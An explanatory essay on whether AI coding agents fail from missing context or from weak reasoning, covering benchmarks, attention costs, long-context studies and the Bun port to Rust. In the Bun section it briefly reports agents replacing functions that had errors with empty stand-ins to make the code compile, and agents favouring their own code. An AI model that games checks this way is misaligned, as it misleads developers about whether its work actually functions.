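# Is AI Coding Limited by Context or by Reasoning?

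## The claim and how it can be tested

A coding agent, such as Anthropic's Claude Code or OpenAI's Codex, is a language model joined to software that lets it read files, change them and run programs. Programmers now give these agents whole tasks, such as fixing a reported bug or adding a feature. The agents still fail at jobs that an experienced colleague would finish, and people disagree about why.

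Many developers, and some researchers at the AI companies, believe that models are already intelligent enough for most programming. They think models are limited instead by how much information they can consider at once, whether they receive the right information, and how well they can operate a computer. Others reply that models still make wrong changes when given all the relevant code, or that handling context is itself part of intelligence. People who accept the first view will work on search, memory and tools, while those who reject it will mostly want a better model.

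### How a coding agent works

The model at the centre of an agent takes in text and produces more text. It handles text as tokens, whole numbers that each stand for a short word or a piece of a longer one. Its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, hold what it retains of the code and documentation in its training data. This is called parametric memory. It can be extensive, but it stops growing when training stops. Whether agents need continual learning (lasting improvement from experience after deployment) is a separate dispute.

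Anything else the model uses must be in its context, the text available to it when it produces its next output. The context window limits how much text the context can hold. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) defines the window as the largest number of tokens a model can use in one call, counting both input and output. The rest of the agent is the harness, the software that gives the model files, tools and instructions and carries out its actions.

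A user of SymPy, a Python library for algebra, once reported that the function `kernS` crashed on the input `(2*x)/(x-1)`, with an error about the code reading the variable `kern` before assigning it. Suppose an agent receives this report and a copy of the library.

The harness first assembles a prompt. In Codex, this contains a list of tools the model may call (a command-line shell, a planning tool, a web search), a note on which folders the agent may write to, any standing instructions from the user, the current directory, and finally the user's request. It does not contain SymPy's source code. The agent then runs in a loop. The model outputs either a message to the user or a tool call, which is a request for the harness to do something. For this bug, a sensible first call is a text search for the name `kernS`. The harness runs the search, appends the result to the prompt, and sends it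 all back to the model. The context now includes a file name, `sympy/core/sympify.py`, and the next call prints the function.

Once the function is in its context, the model can work out the cause. Python raises this error when a function assigns a variable on some paths through the code, but the input takes another path that reads the variable without assigning it. The model writes an edit and the harness applies it. Another call runs the example from the report and then SymPy's existing tests. If a test fails, its error message is added to the context and the loop repeats. The loop ends when the model produces a plain message instead of a tool call.

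Finding the file is retrieval, which means bringing outside information into the context. Running the tests is computer use. Working out the cause and writing the edit are reasoning in the narrow sense, which means drawing correct conclusions and making correct changes from information already in context. These categories overlap, since choosing a good search term also takes some judgement, and much of the later argument depends on this overlap.

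Each trip round the loop adds the new result to the end of the prompt. This hardly matters for the SymPy bug, but on a long job an agent may make hundreds of tool calls, and the accumulated text can fill the context window. Harnesses handle this by compaction, which replaces a long history with a summary. In an early version of Codex, the user typed a command to replace the conversation with a written summary. The current version compacts automatically once the token count passes a threshold, replacing the old history with a shorter list that includes an encrypted item users cannot read. In Claude Code, the model writes the summary. According to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*, the summary keeps design decisions, unresolved bugs and implementation details, and the agent continues with it and the five files it opened most recently. Anthropic acknowledges that compaction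 can discard a detail whose importance becomes clear only later. An agent can therefore lack a fact either because it never found it or because compaction removed it.

Most of the experiments on what limits coding agents use SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python repositories, released with OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). The `kernS` bug is one of these tasks. For each task, the agent receives a real issue report and the repository from before the fix. It must edit the code so that it passes two sets of hidden tests, one that checks the repair and one that checks that nothing else broke. The resolve rate is the share of tasks for which the agent's change passes every required test.

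The tasks in SWE-bench Verified are small. OpenAI's annotators judged that 196 of the 500 would take a developer less than 15 minutes and only 45 would take more than an hour. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that the reference fixes in its sample changed about 17 lines on average, against more than 500 in the tasks of an earlier METR study. The benchmark's design also makes missing context a less likely cause of failure. OpenAI hired 93 developers to screen 1,699 tasks from the original SWE-bench, and removed the 38.3% they flagged for descriptions that left out too much. This was a sensible way to make the scoring fair, but it removed many of the cases in which an agent fails because nobody told it what the user wanted. The context an agent still lacks at the start is mostly code, which it can find in the repository.

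By late 2026 the benchmark had lost its standing as a measure of the best models. The top score had already reached 80.9% when OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) announced that the company would no longer report results, because models had seen some of the fixes in training and some of the tests reject correct work. *SWE-bench Verified*, the page where the research institute Epoch AI tracks scores, now labels the benchmark "Flawed". These problems affect experiments that run one agent under two conditions less than they affect rankings, because a test that rejects every correct fix does so in both conditions, although the effect of memorised fixes is harder to cancel out.

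### Where the claim comes from

An influential early version of the claim appeared in June 2024 in *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays by Aschenbrenner (2024) on where AI was heading. He compared GPT-4 to a smart new hire who had arrived five minutes ago and had not yet read the company's documents or message history, talked to the team or learned the codebase. Such a hire is of little use at first but quite useful after a month, without having become any smarter. Aschenbrenner proposed to "onboard" models in a similar way, for example by putting the background into a very long context. He pointed out that context windows had already grown from about 2,000 tokens in GPT-3 to over a million in Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro.

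Aschenbrenner named two other missing pieces, time to think and the use of a computer. He converted tokens into thinking time by assuming that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute. By that measure, GPT-4 could reason coherently for the equivalent of a few minutes, or a few hundred tokens, and a model that could use millions of tokens would have the equivalent of months. He called removing such obstacles "unhobbling". His evidence that it worked included results on SWE-bench, where GPT-4 resolved about 2% of the tasks by itself and 14% to 23% inside the harness of a coding agent called Devin.

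Aschenbrenner's claim was already broader than "context is the limit". One of his three remedies was to give models more time to think, which helps only if the extra thinking stays on course. He wrote that the models of 2024 went off course or got stuck after a while. He guessed that a small amount of reinforcement learning (training by reward for success) might teach them to correct their errors, but granted that long work would need a new kind of training. Such training would change the model's reasoning, so the new-hire comparison covers only part of his view.

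One objection made the same year was that context windows had become long but had helped less than expected. For a programmer with an autocomplete tool, the main benefit was no longer having to move relevant code close to the cursor. According to the objection, a long window helps little if the model loses track of what it is doing as it writes, and Aschenbrenner's hope of keeping a model on track through millions of tokens restated the problem. In December 2024, OpenAI's results with o3, a model that reasons at length before it answers, greatly weakened the complaint about time to think but did not address the one about long windows.

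The narrower form of the claim appears in *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*, an interview from May 2025. In 2024 Sholto Douglas, who works on reinforcement learning at Anthropic, had said that agents lacked "extra nines of reliability", meaning success rates of 99%, 99.9% and so on. If a job takes 100 steps and any failed step ruins it, a model that gets each step right 99% of the time finishes about 37% of such jobs, and one that gets each step right 99.9% of the time finishes about 90%. In the interview, Patel asked Douglas whether he would still describe the problem that way. Douglas answered that his description had probably been wrong, and that he now saw a lack of context and a lack of ability to make complex changes across many files. He said models could handle great intellectual difficulty when the context was focused and the problem well defined.

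Douglas often supports the context claim, but in his answer he also said that agents struggle with tasks that are vague or need much discovery. He then restated the whole diagnosis in terms of feedback, saying that models do well when they have a good signal of success and struggle when they don't. Missing information, the size of the change and the lack of a check are different obstacles, and an engineer would tackle each differently. A change across forty files, for example, can be hard even for a model that has all forty in its context window.

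His colleague Trenton Bricken, who studies the inner workings of models, disagreed in the same conversation. He still thought the problem was the nines of reliability. He argued that a model with the right prompt and surrounding software can do much more than the average user assumes, but this is also consistent with the context claim. A few minutes earlier, he had said that Claude's slow progress through a Pokémon game looked more like a limitation in its use of a memory system than anything else, which is an explanation based on context.

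Later versions of the claim also combine context and reasoning. Conrad Irwin, on the blog of the code-editor company Zed, argued in August 2025 that language models write code well but cannot maintain clear mental models, by which he meant one picture of what the software should do and another of what it does. An engineer compares the two and decides which to change. When a test fails, Irwin wrote, a language model has to guess whether the code or the test is wrong. Part of his explanation is about context, since models overlook what is absent and overweight what came last. The other part is about reasoning, because comparing two descriptions requires inference even when both are in the context. Nielsen took a more doubtful view in *Just a Little More Context Bro, I Promise, and It’ll Fix Everything*, building on Irwin's point and observing that people solve a problem by revising and simplifying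 a mental model of it, whereas users of language models keep adding text in the hope that it will eventually be enough.

In 2026 the argument shifted from code to knowledge about the company. *Why Software Automation Is Hard*, a LessWrong forum post by a programmer with close to 15 years of experience, argued that agents lack most of the context around the code, such as how many users a product has, how bad an outage would be, and which module went badly wrong the last three times someone changed it. Readers disagreed about whether a larger context window would help. One thought he could still do his engineering job if he lost his long-term memory every night but kept a million words of notes. Another replied that those notes would be whatever he had last happened to write down, in no particular order, and asked whether he would make decent progress.

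Michael Lynch, a programmer who writes about his own projects, blames the software around the models instead. In *Why Are Coding Agents So Dumb?* (October 2026), he argues that the models do most of the work and that this software, which he calls the "agent" and others call the "harness", is the bottleneck. He had a harness called OpenCode add passphrases to a file-sharing site, a change of about 1,500 lines. It split the work into ten subtasks and did them one after another, although they could have run in parallel. Claude Code waited several minutes for tests to finish before drafting a commit message. Another harness stopped two minutes after he had left for the night to ask what to name a branch, and sat idle until morning.

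Few of these complaints concern missing information. The clearest example is Claude Code searching the web to learn about its own features, which a short manual in the installation package would fix. The other complaints concern how an agent organises work, and the harness is not obviously at fault in all of them. In the loop that Bolin describes, an agent stops when the model produces a message instead of another tool call, so the question about the branch name came from the model. A better model might not have asked it, though a better harness might also have kept the agent working. Lynch also objects that a plan from Codex running GPT-6 Astra was a jumble of low-level details, but the text of such a plan comes from the model too. His essay makes a good case that agents waste effort, but it doesn't establish whether the model or the harness is responsible.

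### The argument, premise by premise

Behind these versions is an argument that can be written out in four lines.

1. Models solve very hard problems when all that matters is in view.
2. On real software they fail mainly when something they need is missing from the context or has been lost from it.
3. Supplying what is missing would turn most of these failures into successes.
4. So context, not reasoning, is the limit.

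Evidence for premise 1 comes from problems that state everything the solver needs. A contest problem in programming or mathematics fits on a page, and Douglas named these two fields as the ones where reinforcement learning had brought models to expert performance. But contest problems differ from work in a repository in more than context. They come with a clean test of success, which Douglas counted as a condition for good results. The difficulty may also be different, since a contest solution usually needs one clever idea, while a change to a large program may require keeping dozens of simple facts consistent with each other. A model could be excellent at finding the idea but poor at keeping the facts consistent, even with all of them in its context.

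Premise 2 is a claim about frequency, so testing it requires collecting failures on real software and counting how many involved missing or lost information. A sample of 17-line fixes with clear descriptions will contain fewer such failures than a month of work at a company with twenty years of undocumented decisions, so a low count on SWE-bench Verified would not refute the premise for software in general.

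People who argue from experience often overlook that premise 3 can be false when premise 2 is true. Suppose an agent fails without ever opening the file that contains the bug. It lacked information, so the case supports premise 2. If the experimenter then reruns the task with the file in the prompt and the agent writes a wrong fix, supplying the missing file was not enough for it to succeed. Only an experiment that supplies the missing information can settle whether premise 3 is true, and Nielsen's doubt about ever more context concerns how such experiments would turn out.

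The three premises together do not establish the conclusion in line 4. Even if the right information would fix most failures, a stronger model might fix the same ones by searching better, noticing that something was missing, or inferring it. In that case context and reasoning would both be limits, and "context, not reasoning" would be wrong. To support line 4, an experiment has to vary both and compare the gains, which requires a definition of a limit.

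### What it means for a factor to be the limit

A factor limits an agent's output to the extent that the output rises when that factor improves and the others stay fixed. Under this definition, several factors can limit an agent at once, and how much each one matters depends on the others.

The following invented figures show resolve rates for two models, each working once with its own search and once with oracle context. Oracle context is the information that the experimenter knows the task requires, placed in the prompt from the start.

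| Invented resolve rates | Own search | Oracle context |
|---|---|---|
| Weaker model | 30% | 45% |
| Stronger model | 50% | 80% |

The weaker model with its own search solves 30% of the tasks. Oracle context alone adds 15 points, and the stronger model alone adds 20. If the effects simply added up, both changes together would bring the rate to 65%. The rate in the table is 80%, which is 15 points higher. The simplest explanation is that some tasks need both changes, because the weaker model cannot repair the bug even with the right file, and the stronger model could repair it but does not find the file.

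Because of these 15 points, the same table can support opposite conclusions. A person who improves the model first and the context second will report a gain of 20 points from the model and then 30 from context, and may conclude that context matters more. In the reverse order, the gains are 15 points from context and 35 from the model. Averaging the two orders gives 22.5 points to context and 27.5 to the model, but 15 of the points still appear only when both changes are present.

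The table also shows that premise 3, "Supplying what is missing would turn most failures into successes", can be false for one model and true for its successor. The weaker model fails on 70 of every 100 tasks, and oracle context brings a net gain of 15, about a fifth of the failures. The stronger model fails on 50, and the net gain is 30, or 60% of the failures. Two people who ran the experiment, one with an older model and one with a newer one, could therefore reach opposite conclusions and both be reporting accurately. If real agents behave at all like this, results from 2024 are a poor guide to the agents of late 2026, and the context claim might become more accurate as models improve.

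The two improvements being compared are also of different kinds. Oracle context is meant to be as good as context can get, while the stronger model is just the next one somebody happened to build. Comparing 15 points with 20 therefore compares the largest possible improvement in one factor with an arbitrary improvement in the other, and a still better model would tilt the comparison further. Similarly, the 30 points that context adds for the stronger model do not establish line 4 for that model, because the table has no third row to show what a better model would have gained. A team with a budget can avoid the problem by asking what each gain costs, but there is no similarly easy fix for the general claim that context is *the* limit.

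### Four kinds of test

The most direct test is to supply the missing information. The experimenter takes a task with a known fix, works out which files or facts the fix required, puts them in the prompt, and compares the resolve rate with that of the agent working alone. This test is the right-hand column of the table, and it bears on premise 3 more closely than anything else. But the experimenter chooses the information already knowing the fix. This hardly matters for the `kernS` bug, since the report already names the module. When the symptom appears in one file and the cause is in another, however, naming the second file gives away much of the diagnosis, and the gain attributed to context includes reasoning that the experimenter did for the model. The test can also understate the importance of context, because a prompt containing only the files that the reference fix changed may omit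 a file that a developer would have read but not changed. The experimenter also can supply only what someone can state, and *Why Software Automation Is Hard* points out that much of what experienced engineers know is knowledge they have never explicitly thought about.

The reverse procedure is to withhold information. The experimenter removes something the agent would normally have, such as part of the report, the project's documentation or the ability to run tests, and measures how far the resolve rate falls. This avoids having to guess what the ideal context would be. But a model may still remember a fact from training after it is removed from the context. OpenAI's February 2026 audit used GPT-5 to elicit what other models remembered about SWE-bench Verified. Given a short snippet of a task description, GPT-5.2 produced the fix for a bug in Django, a Python web framework, including the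 class, the method and the new condition. Claude Opus 4.5 recalled a four-line change in the astronomy library Astropy and the comment above it. Given only a task's identifier, Gemini 3 Flash produced details of the task's description and fix. With models like these, a small drop may mean that the information did not matter or that the model already had it. A large drop shows that the agent needs the information, but not that agents usually fail because they lack it.

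A third approach is to change only the model and keep the harness and the tasks the same. SWE-bench has a full leaderboard that ranks complete systems of any design, and a separate "Bash Only" leaderboard for comparing language models directly. The separation is necessary because the harness alone can change scores a great deal. OpenAI noted in 2024 that GPT-4 resolved between 2.7% and 28.3% of the tasks in SWE-bench Lite, an easier subset of the original benchmark, depending on the software around it. A difference that large can't recur at the top of SWE-bench Verified, where less than 20 points remain above the best score of early 2026, but the harness can still distort comparisons to a lesser degree. Epoch AI substantially upgraded its own harness in February 2026, so comparing its scores from before and after that date risks crediting a new model with gains that came from the new harness.

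Even with the same harness, a better score does not isolate the effect of better reasoning. A new model may draw better conclusions, but it may also remember more libraries, search more effectively, or handle a longer context before its results get clearly worse. A defender of the context claim could argue that the new model won because it found the right file more often, and the score alone cannot rule this out. Giving both models oracle context makes the comparison more informative because it largely removes the effect of differences in search. The 45% and 80% scores in the invented table are an example of this comparison.

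The remaining method classifies the agent's failures afterwards, without intervening in its work. An agent's log records every search, every file it opened, every edit and every test result. A person or model reads the logs of failed tasks and sorts them according to whether the agent never opened the relevant file, misread it, lost a fact in compaction, wrote a wrong fix, or stopped without testing. This is the only one of the four methods that looks at failures as they occur in ordinary work, so it is the natural evidence for premise 2. But the log records only events, and the reader has to judge what caused the failure. The reader usually knows the correct fix, which makes a file the agent skipped look like an obvious omission. A failure can also have two causes, each sufficient on its own, and a scheme with one label per failure will count only the one that came first.

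Suppose the agent with the `kernS` report had searched for the wrong word, never opened `sympify.py`, and patched some other function. One reader would call this a context failure because the model never saw the relevant code, while another would call it a reasoning failure because the report contained the line `from sympy.core.sympify import kernS`, which identifies the file.

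## How much a model can keep in view

The advertised context window is only an upper bound on a model's usable context, which is the amount of text it can work with before its results get clearly worse. The model is also limited in how many separate facts it can combine in one step, and a single page of code can exceed that limit. Developers who complain that an agent "ran out of context" may mean any of these three limits, and a larger window removes only the first.

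### Attention and its memory cost

A language model connects one part of a text to another through attention. Suppose a model has reached `count` in `return total / count`, and `count = 0` appears two hundred lines earlier. For every token, each layer of the model computes three lists of numbers: a query, a key and a value. The layer compares the current token's query with the key of every earlier token by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. It converts these scores into weights that sum to 1, uses them to average the values, and passes the result to the next layer. If the earlier `count` gets a large weight, information about where the variable started reaches the line that divides by it.

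With q for the current query, kᵢ and vᵢ for the key and value of token i, and d for the number of entries in a list, the calculation is:

wᵢ = exp(q·kᵢ / √d) ÷ Σⱼ exp(q·kⱼ / √d)

output = Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ

Each layer runs several of these calculations in parallel, in units called heads.

A token attends only to itself and to what came before it, so its keys and values stay the same however the text continues. The software stores them instead of computing them again for every new token. The storage per token, in bytes, is:

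2 × layers × key-value heads × head dimension × bytes per number

The 2 is there because each token has both a key and a value. A model with 80 layers, 8 key-value heads, a head dimension of 128 and 2 bytes per number needs 327,680 bytes per token, or about 0.33 MB. A million tokens need 328 GB, which is more than four 80 GB graphics processors can hold. A second user with a different million tokens needs another 328 GB. Developers can reduce memory use by designing models with fewer key-value heads or storing each number in fewer bytes.

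As a text gets longer, computation grows faster than memory. The model compares each new token with every stored key, so reading a text of n tokens takes about n²/2 comparisons in every head of every layer, and doubling the length quadruples that number.

A longer input also makes it harder for one relevant line to stand out, because the weights must sum to 1. Suppose the relevant token's term, exp(q·k/√d), is 1,000 times as large as that of any irrelevant token. The relevant token gets half of the weight among 1,000 irrelevant tokens, but only about 0.1% among a million. A trained model can partly compensate by making its scores more extreme, but *Lost in Transmission* (Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that the influence of any single token on attention tends to zero as the input grows.

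### Window sizes and scores in late 2026

The table below assumes 10 tokens per line of code, and its memory column is for the 80-layer model above. The last row is the source code of Bun, a program for running JavaScript, as of early 2026.

| Tokens | Lines of code | Stored keys and values |
|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 3,200 | 10 GB |
| 128,000 | 12,800 | 42 GB |
| 1,000,000 | 100,000 | 328 GB |
| 5,354,960 | 535,496 | 1,755 GB |

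Beam AI, which sells AI agents, says OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has a context window of 1.05 million tokens, or about 105,000 lines of code. Gemini 1.5 Pro already accepted about as much in early 2024, so by this comparison windows have hardly grown in more than two years. But models have become much better at finding information in them.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 page introducing the model, gives results on a test called MRCR. The model receives a long conversation that contains several similar requests and has to find a particular one, such as the third of eight. On conversations of 256,000 to 512,000 tokens, Astra scored 100% and its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 91.5%. Between 512,000 and a million tokens, Astra scored 96.3% and Sol scored 73.8%. OpenAI left the cells for the competing Claude and Gemini models blank.

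So Astra can use nearly all of its window for this task. But MRCR mainly tests whether a model can find a passage. A programmer also needs the model to draw conclusions from what it finds, and research on earlier models found a large gap between the two abilities.

### Longer inputs and worse answers

In *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, Du, Tian and colleagues (2025) took short problems that models could solve and made them longer without making them harder. They split each problem into a question and the evidence needed to answer it. They put the evidence at the start of the prompt and the question at the end, and filled the space between with irrelevant text, at first Paul Graham's essays. The problems covered school mathematics, multiple-choice questions, short Python functions, and a simple exercise that listed the values of 50 variables and asked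 for the sum of three.

They ran this version on two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. In a separate run, they asked the models to recite the evidence and the question, counting only exact matches as correct. With 30,000 tokens of input, within its advertised window of 128,000, Llama recited 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice problems perfectly, yet its accuracy on them fell by 24.2%. On the sums, its accuracy had already dropped by 59% at 7,000 tokens, from a baseline of 96%, while its recital score had dropped by only 8%.

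Du and colleagues then replaced the essays with blank space, and the losses mostly shrank but did not disappear. When they moved the evidence to the end, right next to the question, accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral. Finally, they blocked attention to the filler, so that the models attended only to the evidence and the question. With 30,000 blocked tokens, Llama's score on the Python functions fell from 57.3% to 7.3%. The blocked tokens received no attention weight, so they cannot have taken weight away from the relevant ones. The remaining difference from the short prompt was the distance between the evidence and the question. Du and colleagues connect the effect to a bias towards certain positions that models acquire in training, and different training might reduce it.

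Du and colleagues' abstract gives losses of 13.9% to 85% across five models, but the three commercial ones usually lost much less. With 30,000 blank tokens, GPT-4o lost 3.1 points in coding and nothing on the sums, and Gemini 2.0 improved by 6.2 points in mathematics. A Claude model lost 6.0 points in mathematics but 67.6 on the multiple-choice questions, which is so far out of line that it needs checking. The table also gives identical figures for Claude's coding and sums, which may be a copying error. The paper didn't measure how well the commercial models could recite the input, and they sometimes refused to recite a long one, so the claim of perfect retrieval rests on the two open models.

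As a remedy, they had the model recite the relevant evidence first and then solve the problem in a new, short prompt containing only the recital and the question. On the mathematics problems with about 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised Mistral's score from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained at most 4 points on two question-answering tasks from RULER, an established long-context test. The method depends on a correct recital, because the second prompt contains no other evidence.

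These results complicate premise 1 of the context claim, that models do well when everything relevant is in view. The weaker models of 2025 had every fact they needed in view and still got worse as the surrounding text grew. The results also affect how to read experiments with oracle context, because adding the right file to an already long prompt may produce a smaller gain than supplying the file alone.

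Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) covered more models, 18 in all, including Claude 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5. Chroma makes retrieval software, so it benefits if long prompts work badly, but it published the code for its experiments. Its researchers hid a sentence in a long text and asked about it, testing eight text lengths and eleven positions for the sentence. Accuracy fell as the text got longer, and it fell faster when the question and the hidden sentence were less similar in meaning. The better models could match the dissimilar pairs in a short text, so the pairs alone were not too hard for them. The sentence's position made no notable difference.

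The researchers also added near misses, which resembled the right answer but didn't answer the question. When the question asked for the best writing advice from a college classmate, the right answer was to write every week, and a near miss had a college professor recommending writing every day. One near miss lowered accuracy and four lowered it further, with larger drops on longer inputs. Claude models tended to reply that they could not find an answer, while GPT models more often gave a wrong answer confidently. A repository can contain many near misses, such as an old version of a function beside the new one or two settings with almost the same name, so an agent that loads more files also loads more near misses.

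*The Limits of Long-Context Reasoning in Automated Bug Fixing* (2026) compared agents that explored a real code repository step by step with single attempts to write a fix from a long prompt that was certain to include the relevant code. On 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the agents resolved 30.3% with DeepSeek R1 and 15.2% with Qwen3-32B. The paper concludes that the benchmark suits testing agents but is a poor test of coding with a long context. A high score on it is therefore weak evidence that a model can reason well over a full window.

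OpenAI acknowledges in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) that working with a fuller window "can slightly impair performance" in newer models. Together with Astra's results on MRCR, this suggests that a fuller window impairs the best models much less than it did those of 2025, but neither source measures reasoning over long inputs as directly as Du and colleagues did.

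### Combining many facts at once

Models fail some tasks even when their context windows are almost empty. The task here is to identify which database the last line of the following program connects to.

```python
primary = "db1"
spare = "db2"
reader = spare
writer = primary
cache = reader
log = writer
connect(log)
```

To answer, the model has to go from `log` to `writer`, then to `primary`, then to `"db1"`. Finding the line that sets `log` is a simple lookup, because attention can match the name. But that line only gives another name to look up. The model could instead work out every variable's value as it reads, before reaching the last line, which shows which one is needed, but then the amount it must carry forward grows with the number of variables.

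Schnabel and colleagues developed a theory of this difficulty. They split the input at any point into an earlier and a later part, and imagine a solver that sees all of the later part. The solver gets only an *a*-bit summary of the earlier part, written without knowledge of the later part, and *b* tokens from the earlier part, which it chooses after seeing the later part. A problem is easy in their sense if fixed values of *a* and *b* are enough for inputs of any length, and hard if they have to grow with the input.

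Looking up one item is easy because it needs no summary bits and only one token. Deciding whether a string of n binary digits contains more ones than zeros is mildly hard because a running count needs about log₂ n bits, or 10 bits for a thousand digits. Deciding whether a path connects two points in a network is much harder. If the network has m links, a solver fails when *a* grows more slowly than m^(1/3) log m and *b* grows more slowly than m^(1/3). Following a chain of assignments is a special case of this path problem.

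In their experiments, GPT, Claude and Gemini models still handled the easy problems mostly well as the inputs grew. On the hard ones, even the large models did no better than guessing once the inputs reached a length of 200, a tiny fraction of any modern context window. The models also had far more trouble with programs containing two chains of assignments, like the one above, than with simple lookups. The researchers infer that a model can reliably pass only a small, fixed amount of information from earlier to later parts of a text in one step. They do not know what causes this limit and suspect that making a model bigger may not remove it.

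A model can get around this limit by writing out intermediate steps. If it writes "`log` is `writer`, and `writer` is `primary`", each step becomes a lookup. Schnabel and colleagues prove that 2 bits and 3 tokens per step are enough for any problem a computer can decide, although the number of steps may be impractically large. In practice, the reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did very well on the hard problems, sometimes after more than 10,000 tokens of reasoning.

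Models that reason at length are now standard in coding agents, so this limit mostly appears as extra time and cost. It also helps explain why a change across forty files can be hard even when all of them are in context. Such a change may involve very many connections, and a model that reasons too briefly will miss some. An agent can avoid some of this reasoning by running the program and printing the variable.

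### Working past the window

The simplest approach to a large codebase is to load as much of it as fits. *Putting It All into Context* (Jiang, Ruan and colleagues, 2025) gave Gemini 1.5 Pro an entire repository in its prompt and no tools. The model resolved 38% of SWE-bench Verified, compared with 32% for approaches that used carefully tuned agent software. A two-stage method that combined Gemini with Claude 3.7 reached 48.6%. A model of that generation therefore didn't need an elaborate search, at least on small fixes. Agents have since scored far higher, and at 10 tokens a line, a repository stops fitting in the prompt somewhere above 100,000 lines.

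Compaction lets an agent continue after its window fills, but it can lose details. OpenAI therefore introduced an experimental alternative in Codex in September 2026. Astra keeps notes that carry over from one window to the next, and it can search the text of earlier windows. The model can then recover a requirement it left out of its notes, but only if it searches for it.

Some research trains models to decide what to keep in context. *Context as a Tool* (2025) made context management an action that the agent can choose, like running a search, and added examples of this action to the recorded runs used for training. The resulting agent did better on SWE-bench than an agent with no context management and one that compressed its history in a fixed way.

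*Recursive Language Models* (2025) keeps the long text out of the model's context. The harness stores it as a variable in a running Python session, and the model writes code to inspect it. The code might print the first page, search for a word, or cut the text into pieces and send each piece to another call of the model. Only what the code prints enters the main model's context. The harness in *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) cuts off each printout at 20,000 characters, and its instructions forbid the model from answering on its first turn before inspecting the text.

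This method makes the window almost irrelevant, but only if the model uses the method well. A small open model, Qwen3-8B, did poorly on long tasks even inside such a harness. Training it on 1,000 examples from unrelated subjects improved its results by a median of 28.3% across four tasks. The window and the harness stayed the same, so the improvement in handling context came from a change in the model. A sub-call has access only to the piece it receives. If a bug arises from the interaction of two pieces, the main model has to infer that they may interact and bring them together.

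### ARC-AGI-3 under two harnesses

The clearest measurement of how much context management helps in late 2026 comes from puzzle games rather than coding. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games without instructions, in which a player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, gives the same model's scores under two harnesses. Astra's best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness, where the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. Its best score was 99.9% in the Provider Adapter harness, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction.

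Those two scores come from different settings for reasoning effort, but the gap is similar when the setting is the same.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| xhigh | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Raising the effort from low to max adds 45 points in the Standard harness and less than one in the other. This is probably because the model in the Standard harness has to work out much of the game again on each turn, so thinking harder partly makes up for what it has lost. OpenAI's July post describes this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which began every move without the reasoning behind its earlier ones. The official harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced this truncation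 with compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with about a sixth as many output tokens.

The comparison is also evidence that the model matters. Sol scored 7.8% on the benchmark, and Astra later scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, a gain of about 55 points. Better context management added 25 points for Sol and 36 for Astra at its maximum effort, although on different sets of games. As in the invented table of resolve rates, the stronger model gained more from better context, and neither a better model nor better context alone came close to the result of both.

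The experiment measures how much worse a model performs without retained reasoning and compaction. OpenAI already uses both in Codex, and its coding agents still fail at some tasks, so a similar jump in programming is unlikely.

### The port of Bun

Bun's move from Zig to Rust shows how far agents can get on a codebase several times larger than a context window. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Bun's creator, Sumner (2026), describes using Claude to translate 535,496 lines of code in 11 days. He discloses that he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025, and that he used a version of Claude Fable 5 that was not yet public.

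The source came to about 5.4 million tokens, at 10 tokens a line, but it was spread over 1,448 files. These averaged 370 lines, or 3,700 tokens, so a typical file takes up less than 1% of a million-token window. The hard part was making the 1,448 translations fit together. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to map Zig patterns to Rust, and Claude wrote the results into a guide, `PORTING.md`. Other agents then traced how long the program needs each piece of data in memory, which Rust requires programmers to state explicitly, and recorded their findings in a second file. Every agent got the same decisions from these two files, without the discussion behind them.

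Sumner tried the procedure on three files before running it on all the files. One agent translated a file, two others looked for errors, and a fourth applied the corrections. The reviewers worked in separate context windows and saw only the changes, not the translator's reasoning, because Sumner had found that agents tend to be biased toward accepting code they wrote. In one case, a reviewer found that code that had compiled and looked plausible would free a piece of memory while another library was still using it.

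At the peak, about 64 agents ran at once. Their first attempt at the full job failed within minutes because they shared one copy of the repository, and one agent's `git` commands undid the work of others. Later, when they were asked to make the code compile, they replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. Sumner corrected both problems by changing the instructions. About 16,000 compiler errors, and then the failing tests, showed what work remained, so no agent had to track the project's progress.

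According to Bun, the work would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. The agents read about 113 tokens for every token they wrote, mostly text the system had already processed and stored. All of Bun's existing tests passed on every platform before the merge. There is also some outside evidence that the result works. Willison (2026), a programmer and blogger, found in his copy of Claude Code the number of a Bun version that had not been publicly released, which fits Sumner's statement that Claude Code runs on the Rust version.

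The port introduced 19 known bugs, all since fixed, and they did not all have the same cause. In one, an agent put in a temporary value of 64 where the original used 2,048, with a comment that a later phase would supply the right number. Later agents did not act on the comment, and large projects crashed. In another, the agents translated Zig's `assert` as Rust's `debug_assert!`, which Rust removes from released versions, along with any work done inside it. The translator had the whole line in front of it and needed only to apply this fact about Rust. Most of the 19 bugs came from code like this, which looks the same in both languages but behaves differently.

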